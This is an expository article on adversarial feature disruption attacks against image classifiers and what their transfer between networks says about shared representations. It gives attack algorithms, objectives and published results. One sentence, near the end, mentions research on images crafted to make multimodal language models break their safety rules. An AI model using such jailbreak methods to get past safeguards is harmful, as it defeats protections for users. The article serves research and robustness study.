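# Feature disruption attacks as tests of whether neural networks share representations

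## Adversarial perturbations, layers and the idea of shared features

A feature disruption attack is a small change to an image, optimized to disrupt the activations in a middle layer of a neural network. The changed image often also misleads networks that the attacker didn't use to build it. Some researchers read this as a sign that independently trained networks represent the world with the same internal features. Whether that follows depends on what "the same" means and on what else could make an attack transfer between networks.

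### Layers, activations and features

An image classifier takes in an image as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a score for each class it knows. Between the two lies a chain of layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole network as a composition of functions,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

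in which each layer works on the output of the layer before. A layer with $D$ units turns an image into $D$ numbers, the layer's activations. Treated as a vector, these are the layer's representation of that image. Run $N$ images through the network, stack the vectors, and the result is an $N \times D$ matrix with a row for every image and a column for every unit. Most comparisons of two networks' insides start from two such matrices, made from the same images.

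A feature is a property of the input that the network computes, such as the presence of a curve at a certain angle. Formally, it is a function that takes an image and returns one number. Sometimes a single unit represents it, and sometimes a direction does, meaning a weighted combination of units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated individual units, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. Both sets looked equally coherent, so it isn't obvious that single units deserve special attention.

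### Small changes with large effects

The same 2013 paper reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks: images that a network classifies correctly until someone adds a change too faint to notice. The attacker searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network's loss (its measure of error) as large as possible, within a limit on size:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le b.$$

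Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class and $b$ the budget. The L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Ordinary digital images store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by up to 16.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single unit to show why a small perturbation can have a large effect. Suppose the unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker changes every input by $b$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $bmn$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $b = 16/255$ the sum rises by about $9{,}400\,m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they typically move the sum by only about $24\,m$. This is why a network can tolerate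 noise and still be fooled by a perturbation no larger than the noise.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximizes the loss on the true class and succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class in advance, called the intended class, and minimizes the loss toward it.

Transfer means that an attack built on one network, the source model, also works on another, the target model. To exclude the target model's ordinary mistakes, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measure transfer only on images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the source model after it. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer, even between networks trained on different images. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two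 halves, and trained two small networks on one half and a third on the other. The smallest perturbations that fooled one network of the first pair fooled the other 6% or 26% of the time, depending on which served as source. They fooled the network trained on the other half 5 to 6% of the time. Random noise of similar size caused errors on 2 to 3% of images, so the effect was real but modest for perturbations of this size.

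### The universality claim

The idea that networks share features has a separate history in research on what the parts of a network do. In *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented it as one of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this claim universality. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

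They inspected vision networks unit by unit and found curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four networks of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out that earlier comparisons based on correlation could mislead. A unit that responds to fur texture and a unit that responds to a dog's body will fire on many of the same photographs, so the two correlate strongly even though they compute different things.

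Those earlier comparisons were called convergent learning. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an AlexNet-style network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it best. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The match is worst in the middle of the network, which feature disruption attacks target.

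The information in a unit with no match in another network may still be spread across several of that network's units, so Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of a few units in the other. This worked well in the first two layers, where each prediction needed an average of 4.7 and 2.5 units respectively. They concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but different individual units within them. For the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of units, and the researchers could not tell whether the representations differed or the fitting had failed.

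### Four things that "alike" can mean

Two networks can give the same predictions on ordinary images. They can also respond similarly to small changes, so that a perturbation that raises one network's loss also raises the other's. Checking for either similarity does not require examining their internal representations.

The other two concern layers. Two layers hold the same information up to a linear map if multiplying one layer's activation matrix by some invertible matrix gives the other's, at least approximately. Scores such as linear CKA measure a stricter, related property. The linear-map requirement can be very weak. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that when a layer has more units than there are test images, any two full-rank representations meet it. Finally, two networks can have the same individual features, so that what one unit or direction computes in the first has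 a counterpart in the second. Universality is a claim about this last kind of sharing.

Tramèr and colleagues built a small example in which two models predict well without sharing features. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and equal signs in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. The quadratic model can compute this product, but the linear model can't, so it continues to use the pen strokes. Both models remained vulnerable, but to different changes. Flipping the sign of the central pixels fools the quadratic model but doesn't affect the linear one, while the ordinary gradient attack on the linear model doesn't affect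 the quadratic one. The data are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

Here the models responded differently to perturbations, so a transfer test would expose the difference. But networks with different units can also respond identically. For example, one network might have a layer with two linear units that compute $u$ and $v$, while another has a layer whose units compute $u+v$ and $u-v$, with the next layer set up to undo the mixing. The two networks give the same output on every image, attacked or not, so transfer is perfect even though no unit in one layer computes what a unit in the other does.

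A defender of universality can reply that $u$ still exists as a direction in the second network. That is true, but by this standard any two layers that match up to a linear map share all their features, so the claim about individual features adds nothing to the linear match. A stronger claim requires a reason to count only some directions as real features. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that decompose activations into many rarely active directions, are one attempt to provide that reason.

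### Why transfer looked like evidence

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different models often give the same wrong answer. They attacked a deep network on MNIST and gave the altered images to a much simpler softmax classifier, which is close to linear. When both models were wrong, the simpler one chose the same digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. To explain this, they proposed that networks trained on one task learn similar functions, which all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data.

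Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this into a claim about features. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some positive $\rho$. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

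for some positive $\gamma$. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature: a real pattern in the data, helpful for classification, which a small perturbation can reverse. Two networks trained on similar data will probably pick up similar patterns of this kind, and an attack that reverses them will then work on both.

Ilyas and colleagues took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and perturbed each one so that a network would assign it to a different class, chosen by a fixed rule from its true class. They relabelled each image with the intended class and trained a new network on the result. Every label looked wrong to a human, yet the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the intended classes. The researchers then trained five architectures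 on images made this way with a ResNet-50. Attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 also succeeded more often against the architectures that learned more from those images.

The result covers only five architectures and, more importantly, is based entirely on measurements of the networks' outputs. It is good evidence that different networks depend on the same patterns in the pixels, but it doesn't show whether they represent those patterns in matching units or directions, as universality claims.

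A newer account concerns how features are arranged within a layer. Olah and colleagues use "superposition" to mean that a network spreads one feature over units that mainly serve others, apparently to represent more features than it has units. These features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues from toy models and a ResNet18 that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In the synthetic networks of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the transfer of attacks between models rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features converged. If real networks behave similarly, two of them could have the same features in different arrangements and show hardly any transfer, so failed transfer would be weak evidence against shared features.

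### Other reasons an attack might transfer

A little calculus separates the main rivals. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the source and target models' losses with respect to the image. Suppose the attacker takes one step of length $b$ along $g_s$, measuring length in the ordinary Euclidean way. To a first approximation the target model's loss rises by

$$b \,\|g_t\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyse transfer along these lines. Only $\cos\theta$ has to do with likeness. The other factors are the size of the attack and the sensitivity of the target model, and either can be large when the likeness is slight.

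A transfer rate is weak evidence that two networks are alike unless the size of the perturbation is known. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their MNIST perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to an unusually large 0.1, keeping the direction fixed, the transfer rate between the same two networks rose from 6% to 96%. Random noise of the larger size still caused errors on less than 3% of images, so the direction mattered, but a weak alignment between the networks was enough when the perturbation was large. Between networks trained on different halves of the data, the enlarged attacks succeeded 22 to 50% of the time.

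If $\|g_t\|$ is large, the target model is fragile, and attacks from many source models will succeed against it, including models it barely resembles. Demontis and colleagues found across digits, faces and Android malware that transfer depends strongly on the target model's own vulnerability. It also depends on the source model, since simpler models tend to have a steadier loss, which makes it easier to find a perturbation that works on other models. To rule out fragility as the explanation, an experimenter has to hold the target model fixed and vary the source.

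The remaining rival explanation is that the two models draw similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted class changes. Tramèr and colleagues measured this for pairs of models on MNIST. For two neural networks, the source model's boundary lay on average 1.64 away from an image in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart, so an attack of length 5 went well past both. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in random directions and in directions toward real images of another class. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) goes further, arguing that transfer depends solely on where the two boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. That is true almost by definition, since an image fools a model exactly when it lands on the wrong side of that model's boundary. It competes with the shared-features explanation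 only if boundaries can also end up close because both models fit the same data, whatever goes on inside them.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that for most images, the gradients of different models were nearly orthogonal, yet their decision boundaries aligned well. The formula above partly explains how both can be true. In 150,528 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.05 would look like zero but be about twenty times the value expected by chance.

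Targeted attacks are harder for these rival explanations to account for, since fragility alone gives no particular reason for a model to choose the attacker's target class. Early results gave little support to the idea of shared features. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. Later attacks have done better, but agreement on a wrong class needs a baseline too, because two models that tend towards the same wrong class will often agree without sharing much else. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s.

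## How attacks on a middle layer work and where they transfer

An ordinary attack uses the loss at the source model's output, so every layer of that model shapes the perturbation. A feature disruption attack uses only the layers up to a chosen layer $l$. If two networks compute similar things up to layer $l$ and differ only after it, a perturbation made this way should transfer between them better than an ordinary one. Several groups built such attacks between 2018 and 2020, and one group tested three source models layer by layer to find where transfer was best.

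### One attack, step by step

Write $h_l(x)$ for the source model's representation of image $x$ at layer $l$. The attacker picks a layer and a loss $J$ that depends only on the activations there. Starting from the original image, $x_0 = x$, the attacker repeats six steps:

1. Run the current image $x_k$ through the source model as far as layer $l$.
2. Compute $J$ from the activations $h_l(x_k)$.
3. Send the gradient back through the layers to the pixels. This gives the rate at which $J$ changes with each pixel value.
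4. Scale the gradient to a fixed size and add it to a running total, $m_{k+1} = m_k + \nabla J / \|\nabla J\|_1$. This total, the momentum, keeps the attack from zigzagging.
5. Move every pixel value by a small amount $a$ in the direction that lowers $J$: $x_{k+1} = x_k - a \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{k+1})$.
6. Clip any value that now lies more than the budget $b$ from the original, or outside the range of a valid image.

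The attack in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) takes ten steps of 1.6/255 each, so the total change cannot exceed its budget of 16/255. Other attacks take larger steps and rely on clipping to stay within budget.

The attacker can still change only the pixels, so it can reach only activations that some permitted image produces. Adding a vector directly to the activations removes that limit, so it is a different experiment.

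### What the attacker optimizes

The simplest objective is to move the representation as far as possible from where it started:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{\|h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}.$$

The objective does not specify a class or a direction. For the attack to transfer, the target model only has to depend on some of the same image properties as the source model. Dispersion reduction, which evens out the activations within a layer, is another undirected objective.

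Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, started from a weakness of output-layer attacks. They took the activations that attacked images produce and reconstructed images from them, a technique known as feature inversion. The reconstructions still looked much like the original photographs, so the middle layers had kept most of the original content even though the output was wrong. Their Feature Disruptive Attack therefore works on every nonlinear layer at once. At each position in a layer, they compare the activations for the clean image with the average across channels. Let $h_l^{+}$ collect the activations that were above this average and $h_l^{-}$ those that were below it. The attacker maximizes

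$$\sum_l \Big( \log \|h_l^{-}(x+\delta)\|_2 - \log \|h_l^{+}(x+\delta)\|_2 \Big),$$

which weakens what was strong and strengthens the rest. The premise is that strong activations support the current prediction. Ganeshan and colleagues treat this as a usable approximation.

The attack does remove content. Images made with it on an Inception-V3 classifier were tried on Show-and-Tell, a system that writes captions for images. CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match those written by people, fell from 103.2 to 4.9, compared with 2.8 for an input of pure noise. Output-layer attacks left the score between 47 and 49. But Show-and-Tell contains a further-trained copy of the same Inception-V3, so this result does not show whether the attack transfers between independently trained networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Fusing Logits of Top-1 Decomposed Feature* (2023) reports a fairer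 test, in which Feature Disruptive Attacks built on Inception-v4 fooled three other ordinary ImageNet networks 69 to 85% of the time and four adversarially trained networks 7 to 28% of the time.

The Intermediate Level Attack rests on an explicit assumption about shared features. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, suppose that networks have similar low-level features and diverge from some layer onward, and they aim for the last layer before the divergence. The attacker first makes an ordinary adversarial example $x'$ and records how far it moved the representation, $\Delta' = h_l(x') - h_l(x)$. The attacker then looks for a second image $x''$ that goes further the same way. In the later version, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, mostly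 use the plain projection

$$\max_{x''}\ \Delta'' \cdot \Delta', \qquad \Delta'' = h_l(x'') - h_l(x).$$

The pixel budget limits the size of the perturbation in the image but doesn't directly limit the size of $\Delta''$. Two equally faint perturbations can therefore move layer $l$ by very different amounts.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack built on a ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of a second network, SENet18, to 44.4%. The Intermediate Level Attack, applied to seven successive layers of the ResNet-18 in turn, reduced it to 34.7, 36.5, 42.6, 34.7, 27.4, 42.4 and 43.4%. The fifth layer, at the end of the third of the ResNet-18's four blocks, worked best against SENet18 and also against the other two target models.

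The Feature Distribution Attack of Inkawhich and colleagues shares its initials with the Feature Disruptive Attack but works differently. For each chosen layer and class, they train a small separate network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, to judge from the activations whether the image belongs to that class. Let $g_{l,t}$ be the probability that this classifier gives for the intended class $t$. The attacker maximizes

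$$g_{l,t}\big(h_l(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\, \frac{\|h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}.$$

The first term makes the activations resemble those of the intended class, and the second (the relative-distance term) moves them away from their original values. A variant replaces the second term with a penalty on resemblance to the true class. For the attack to transfer, the changes that make an image look like class $t$ at layer $l$ of the source model must also make it look like class $t$ to the target model. This requirement is weaker than universality because the small classifier can combine the layer's units in any way that works.

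### The layer sweep of 2020

Inkawhich and colleagues used three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Each served as the source for attacks on the other two, giving six transfer directions. In each network, they chose 10 to 14 depths, ending with the output layer, and trained classifiers at those depths for ten classes, including grey owl, fire truck and parachute. They took test images from the same ten classes and tried to push each image toward each of the other nine. They counted only images that both the source and target models classified correctly before the attack. They recorded how often the target model made any error and how often it gave the intended class.

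The attack from the best layer of DenseNet-121 produced the intended class 34% of the time, averaged over the two target models. The figure was 18% for ResNet-50 and only 2.3% for VGG-19. For a given source model, the curve of success against depth had the same shape for each target model, and the best attacks used a layer before the output layer.

"Middle layer" is a loose description, because the best layer for these attacks is close to three quarters of the way through each of the three networks. In DenseNet-121 it follows 42 of the 58 dense layers, in ResNet-50 it is the twelfth of 16 residual blocks, and in VGG-19 it is the fourteenth of 19 layers with weights.

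The researchers kept these layers in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 for a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a random intended class for each image. They left out VGG-19 as a source because it had done badly. Each cell below gives the percentage of errors, then the percentage of images assigned to the intended class. The last three columns are versions of the Feature Distribution Attack.

| Source and target model | Output layer, no momentum | Output layer, with momentum | Class term only | Class term and penalty on the true class | Class term and relative-distance term |
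|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | 23.1 / 0.3 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 81.2 / 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 21.4 / 0.6 | 45.5 / 2.2 | 64.3 / 18.1 | 91.9 / 23.4 | 81.7 / 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 20.2 / 0.5 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 82.6 / 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | 22.4 / 0.3 | 46.7 / 1.3 | 54.6 / 6.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

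When transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the best middle-layer attack produced the intended class 30.9% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the better output-layer attack and about 0.1% for a random guess. Fragility alone can't explain why the middle-layer attack's success rate is so far above chance.

The relative-distance term raised success in this direction from 18.1% to 30.9%, even though its weight $\eta$ is only $10^{-6}$. This is probably because the class term loses its gradient once the small classifier is almost certain. Each step depends only on the direction of the total gradient, so even a tiny second term can then determine how the image changes. If so, the extra success comes from continuing to shift the activations after the classifier is already almost certain. That would agree with the general observation in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) that larger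 disturbances in the middle layers go with higher transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) likewise designed their attack to get both the direction and the size of the shift right.

### What happens inside the target model

Most transfer experiments record only the target model's answer. Inkawhich and colleagues also examined its layers, using classifiers trained on the target model's own activations. They define the disruption at a layer as the rise in the probability of the intended class there:

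$$\text{disruption}_l = g_{l,t}\big(h_l(x+\delta)\big) - g_{l,t}\big(h_l(x)\big).$$

Output-layer attacks caused large disruption in the last layers of the source model but not necessarily in those of the target model. Attacks from the best middle layer caused high disruption throughout both models. The maximum disruption in any layer of a target model was around 80% when the attack came from DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, and around 40% when it came from VGG-19.

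This is better evidence about representations than a success rate, because it shows that the image had begun to resemble the intended class in layers well before the target model's output. But it doesn't show that the two networks use the same units or directions, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each network, and each could find the class wherever that network encoded it. In the example from the previous section, where one layer computes $u$ and $v$ and the other computes $u+v$ and $u-v$, the disruption could be equal in both.

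Disrupting a middle layer also doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed at the output. The peak disruption of about 80% is more than double the 34% average success rate of attacks from DenseNet-121. The same group examined this drop in a later paper that year, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020). When they attacked only middle layers, disruption fell sharply over the last few layers.

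The VGG-19 results make it hard to treat transfer as a measure of similarity. Attacks from DenseNet-121 made VGG-19 give the intended class 29% of the time, but attacks from VGG-19 averaged 2.3% on the other two networks. On most definitions, similarity is the same in both directions, so something about the source model other than its similarity to the target must account for most of the gap.

### Does the peak mark the end of shared features?

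Inkawhich and colleagues propose that early layers build features that suit the data, while later layers adapt them to that particular network's classifier. On this reading, targeted success peaks where features change from data-specific to model-specific. If they are right, a feature disruption attack could help test universality by locating the depth at which independently trained networks stop sharing features.

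Their main evidence comes from 500 images, for which they measured how far the small classifiers' probabilities at each layer diverged from the source model's output probabilities. Agreement was low in early layers and rose sharply just after the best layer for transfer. They infer that attacks from later layers overfit to the source model's output. That may well be true, but they compared the source model only with itself. A layer can agree closely with its own network's output and still be very similar to a layer in another network, especially when both networks have learned the same labels.

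The peak's fixed position across target models is also ambiguous. It fits equally well with all the networks sharing features up to that depth and with the peak being a property of the source model alone. In fact, Huang and colleagues could choose a nearly optimal layer for the Intermediate Level Attack without looking at any target model, by picking the last layer at which the size of the disturbance still showed a peak.

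Shared features alone also don't explain why transfer rises with depth before it peaks. In the convergent-learning study of 2015, units matched best in the first layer, and the match worsened through the fourth, so if transfer depended only on sharing, attacks on the earliest layers would transfer best. Inkawhich and colleagues explain the rise by saying that early layers have not yet formed the concepts of the classes. That is reasonable, but it means that transfer depends on at least two things, how much the networks share and how far a layer has formed those concepts, so the peak need not fall where either of them changes.

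They also found a rival explanation in their measurements. To measure how well a layer separates classes, they counted how many tiny attack steps an image needed before the layer's classifier was 99.9% confident in another class, and subtracted the number needed for the image's own class. The difference was generally largest in DenseNet-121, the best source network, and smallest in VGG-19, the worst, where it was much lower. When classes lie close together in a layer, a step toward the intended class is also a step toward others, which would weaken the attack even if the target model had identical features. However, a ranking of three networks is too little evidence to decide between the explanations.

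Huang and colleagues explain the peak geometrically. Their projection treats the decision boundary, as seen from layer $l$, as flat. This approximation improves at later layers because fewer nonlinear steps remain before the output. The direction of an ordinary attack also gets closer to one that fools many networks at once. Near the output, however, the source model's boundary becomes exactly flat while the consensus boundary of many networks doesn't, and the attack gets worse again.

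They tested both parts of this account. When they guided the attack with a perturbation that fooled four networks together, transfer from early layers improved considerably and transfer from late layers hardly changed. So early layers had done badly partly because the guide was poor there. They then added three layers before the output of a ResNet-18, and transfer declined less steeply toward the end when those layers had nonlinear activations than when they didn't. Both tests concern the Intermediate Level Attack, and the Feature Distribution Attack uses no such guide. Still, if a few added nonlinearities can change how quickly transfer falls off, the shape of the curve doesn't depend only on which features the networks share.

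#### Adding other layers, and the output, to the attack

The follow-up study gives more evidence against the idea that the output layer is too specific to the source model to be useful. Inkawhich and colleagues extended the attack to several layers by summing their objectives, and optionally added the ordinary loss at the source model's output. In transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, attacking the output layer alone produced the intended class 3.0% of the time, and attacking a single middle layer did so 19.4% of the time. Attacking both raised the rate to 40.3%. Five middle layers reached 38.6% without the output and 57.9% with it. Adding the output to the single middle layer should not have doubled the success rate if features after the peak were mainly peculiar to the source model.

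Using the output layer weakened the attack in one setting. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes to attack networks with only 15 broad classes. Adding the output loss to the five-layer attack reduced its success rate against one of these networks from 45.5% to 36.3%. They suggest that the two models' decision boundaries were too different. The output layer therefore seems at least as specific to the set of labels as to the individual network.

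Another result from the same study favours shared features more directly. The researchers made two 15-class datasets with no images in common. Ten of the classes appeared in both but contained different kinds: "bird" included juncos and magpies in one set, robins and chickadees in the other. Attacks using five layers and the output of a ResNet-50 trained on the first set made a DenseNet-121 trained on the second give the intended class 63.1% of the time. When both models had trained on the second set, the figure was 78.5%. With attacks on the output layer alone, the corresponding figures were 11.7% and 21.4%. So the transfer doesn't require the networks to have memorized quirks of the same photographs. However, both sets came from ImageNet, and with so few classes an untargeted error would fairly often give the intended class by chance.

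In another experiment, the researchers started from random noise and set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They optimized the images for 200 steps on ResNet-50, using four middle layers and the output. DenseNet-121 assigned 65.8% of the resulting images to the intended class, compared with 10.1% for an output-layer attack. Because the attack started from noise, it had to build the images entirely from what the source model responds to, so the result can't depend on how close an original photograph lay to a decision boundary.

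#### How weak was the output-layer baseline?

All the targeted attacks in the 2020 sweep ran for ten steps, which put output-layer attacks at a disadvantage. As the source model becomes confident in the intended class, the usual cross-entropy loss approaches zero and its gradient shrinks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) lists vanishing gradients among the particular difficulties of targeted attacks. A 2021 review by Zhao, Liu and Larson, summarized in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), found that earlier tests had used too few steps. With enough steps, simple output-layer attacks transferred well, and they transferred even better with a loss that directly raises the intended class's raw score.

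*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for this raw-score loss, combined with input transformations that help transfer. Attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-50 produced the intended class 17.4% of the time after 20 steps, 38.6% after 100 and 43.5% after 300. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the rates were 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%. The test images and settings differ from those of the 2020 sweep, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but a large part of the original gap between 2.2% and 30.9% must have come from how the researchers optimized the output-layer attack. Attacks from VGG-16 on ResNet-50 reached only 11.6% after 300 steps. VGG was therefore a poor source for this output-layer attack too, so the cause isn't confined to its middle layers.

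### Errors without the intended class

Attacks from early layers caused many errors in the 2020 sweep but seldom produced the intended class. The disruption measurements show how this happens. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked from the earliest layer they tried, that layer's activations came to resemble the intended class, but the resemblance faded in later layers. Those layers amplified the change to the activations, though not toward any particular class.

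The explanation is probably that early layers compute edges, colours and simple textures, which occur in almost every class, so changing them gives the attacker little control over what the later layers compute. A classifier trained on an early layer can still find some statistical difference between owls and fire trucks, and the attack will exploit it, but the rest of the network need not rely on that difference. Corrupting the edges throughout an image is nevertheless an effective way to cause some error, because 999 of 1,000 possible classes count as errors and only one is the class the attacker intended.

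An attack does not need class information to cause errors. A separate test of untargeted attacks, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, included the plain distance objective, which ignores classes. With DenseNet-121 as the source and VGG-19 as the target, this objective did slightly better than the versions with a class term. At 8/255, the version that combined distance with a push away from the true class caused errors on 79% of images on average, 27 percentage points more than the best output-layer attack.

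So the target model can have a high error rate even if the two networks share only edge and texture detectors. Most transfer studies report only errors, so their results are weaker evidence about whether networks share high-level features than targeted results are.

### Newer attacks and newer networks

The three networks in the sweep are all convolutional and date from 2014 to 2016. Vision transformers have since become common. They divide an image into patches and let every patch draw on information from all the others. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred transfer attacks. The untargeted attacks ran for ten steps with a budget of 16/255, usually with a ResNet-50 as the source. The table gives the percentage of errors for four of these attacks on three convolutional networks and one transformer, ViT.

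| Attack | Works on | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | output layer | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | middle layer | 68.7 | 64.6 | 33.4 | 12.8 |
| GRA | output layer | 84.6 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 46.3 |
| Blackbox Feature-driven Attack | middle layer | 94.1 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 52.7 |

The Intermediate Level Attack beats the momentum attack on two of the convolutional networks but not on Inception-v3 or the transformer. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack does far better, by giving less weight to activations peculiar to the source model. But GRA, which only changes how the attacker calculates the gradient, comes fairly close without using a middle layer. Good transfer therefore doesn't require an attack on internal features, and a poor result from one such attack can be due more to the attack's design than to any difference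 between the networks.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined an attack that was aimed at a whole layer but in effect used one pattern. The attack trains a generator, a network that produces perturbations, to push the activations of one VGG-16 layer as far as possible from their original values. About 83% of the layer's 512 channels hardly changed. The eight that changed most all responded to circular textures, and the perturbations looked like circular textures too.

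They then trained separate generators for individual channels and tried them on 41 ImageNet networks. Using one perturbation per image, from the generator that ranked highest in a preliminary trial, they changed the predictions of convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier attack. The figures for seven transformers were 25.0% and 18.9%. Nakka and Alahi conclude that convolutional networks have similar underlying neurons. Their experiment brings attacks closer to testing universality's claim about individual features, but they measured only changes in the final prediction, and a strong texture could change the prediction of a network that has no channel for it. They also tested only one layer, chosen from earlier work, so the study can't show whether the peak found in 2020 recurs in newer networks.

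Other work suggests that the best features to attack aren't confined to one level. Luo and Ge (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, found that existing feature-level attacks mainly disturb the semantic content of an image, and that also disturbing texture and edges improves transfer. In language models that accept images, *FORCE* (2025) found that images altered to make a model break its safety rules transfer poorly when they rely on features from early layers. That fits the weak targeted results from early layers in the 2020 sweep, although the models and the aim of the attack are very different.

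## Measuring how alike two networks' representations are

A transfer rate depends on the attack's design and the target model's fragility, as well as on how alike the two networks are. Similarity measures avoid the first two complications because they involve no attack. Each one reduces two layers' activation matrices to a single number, whose meaning depends on which differences the measure counts. The differences counted by linear CKA, the most popular measure, are often not the ones that affect an attack.

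### Linear CKA

Let $R$ and $R'$ be the two activation matrices, made from the same $N$ images. First subtract each column's mean, so that every unit's activations average zero over the images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the layers with

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top} R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top} R\|_F \, \|R'^{\top} R'\|_F}.$$

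Each entry of $R'^{\top}R$ corresponds to one unit from each network. It is far from zero when the two units' activations rise and fall together across the images, or when one rises as the other falls. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ sums the squares of all the entries, so the numerator measures how strongly the two layers vary together. The denominator compares each layer with itself, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

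Linear CKA has an equivalent definition in terms of images instead of units. The $N \times N$ matrix $RR^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of images' representations. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and the dot product is the linear kernel. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two networks' matrices, each written out as one long vector. It is therefore high when pairs of images that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

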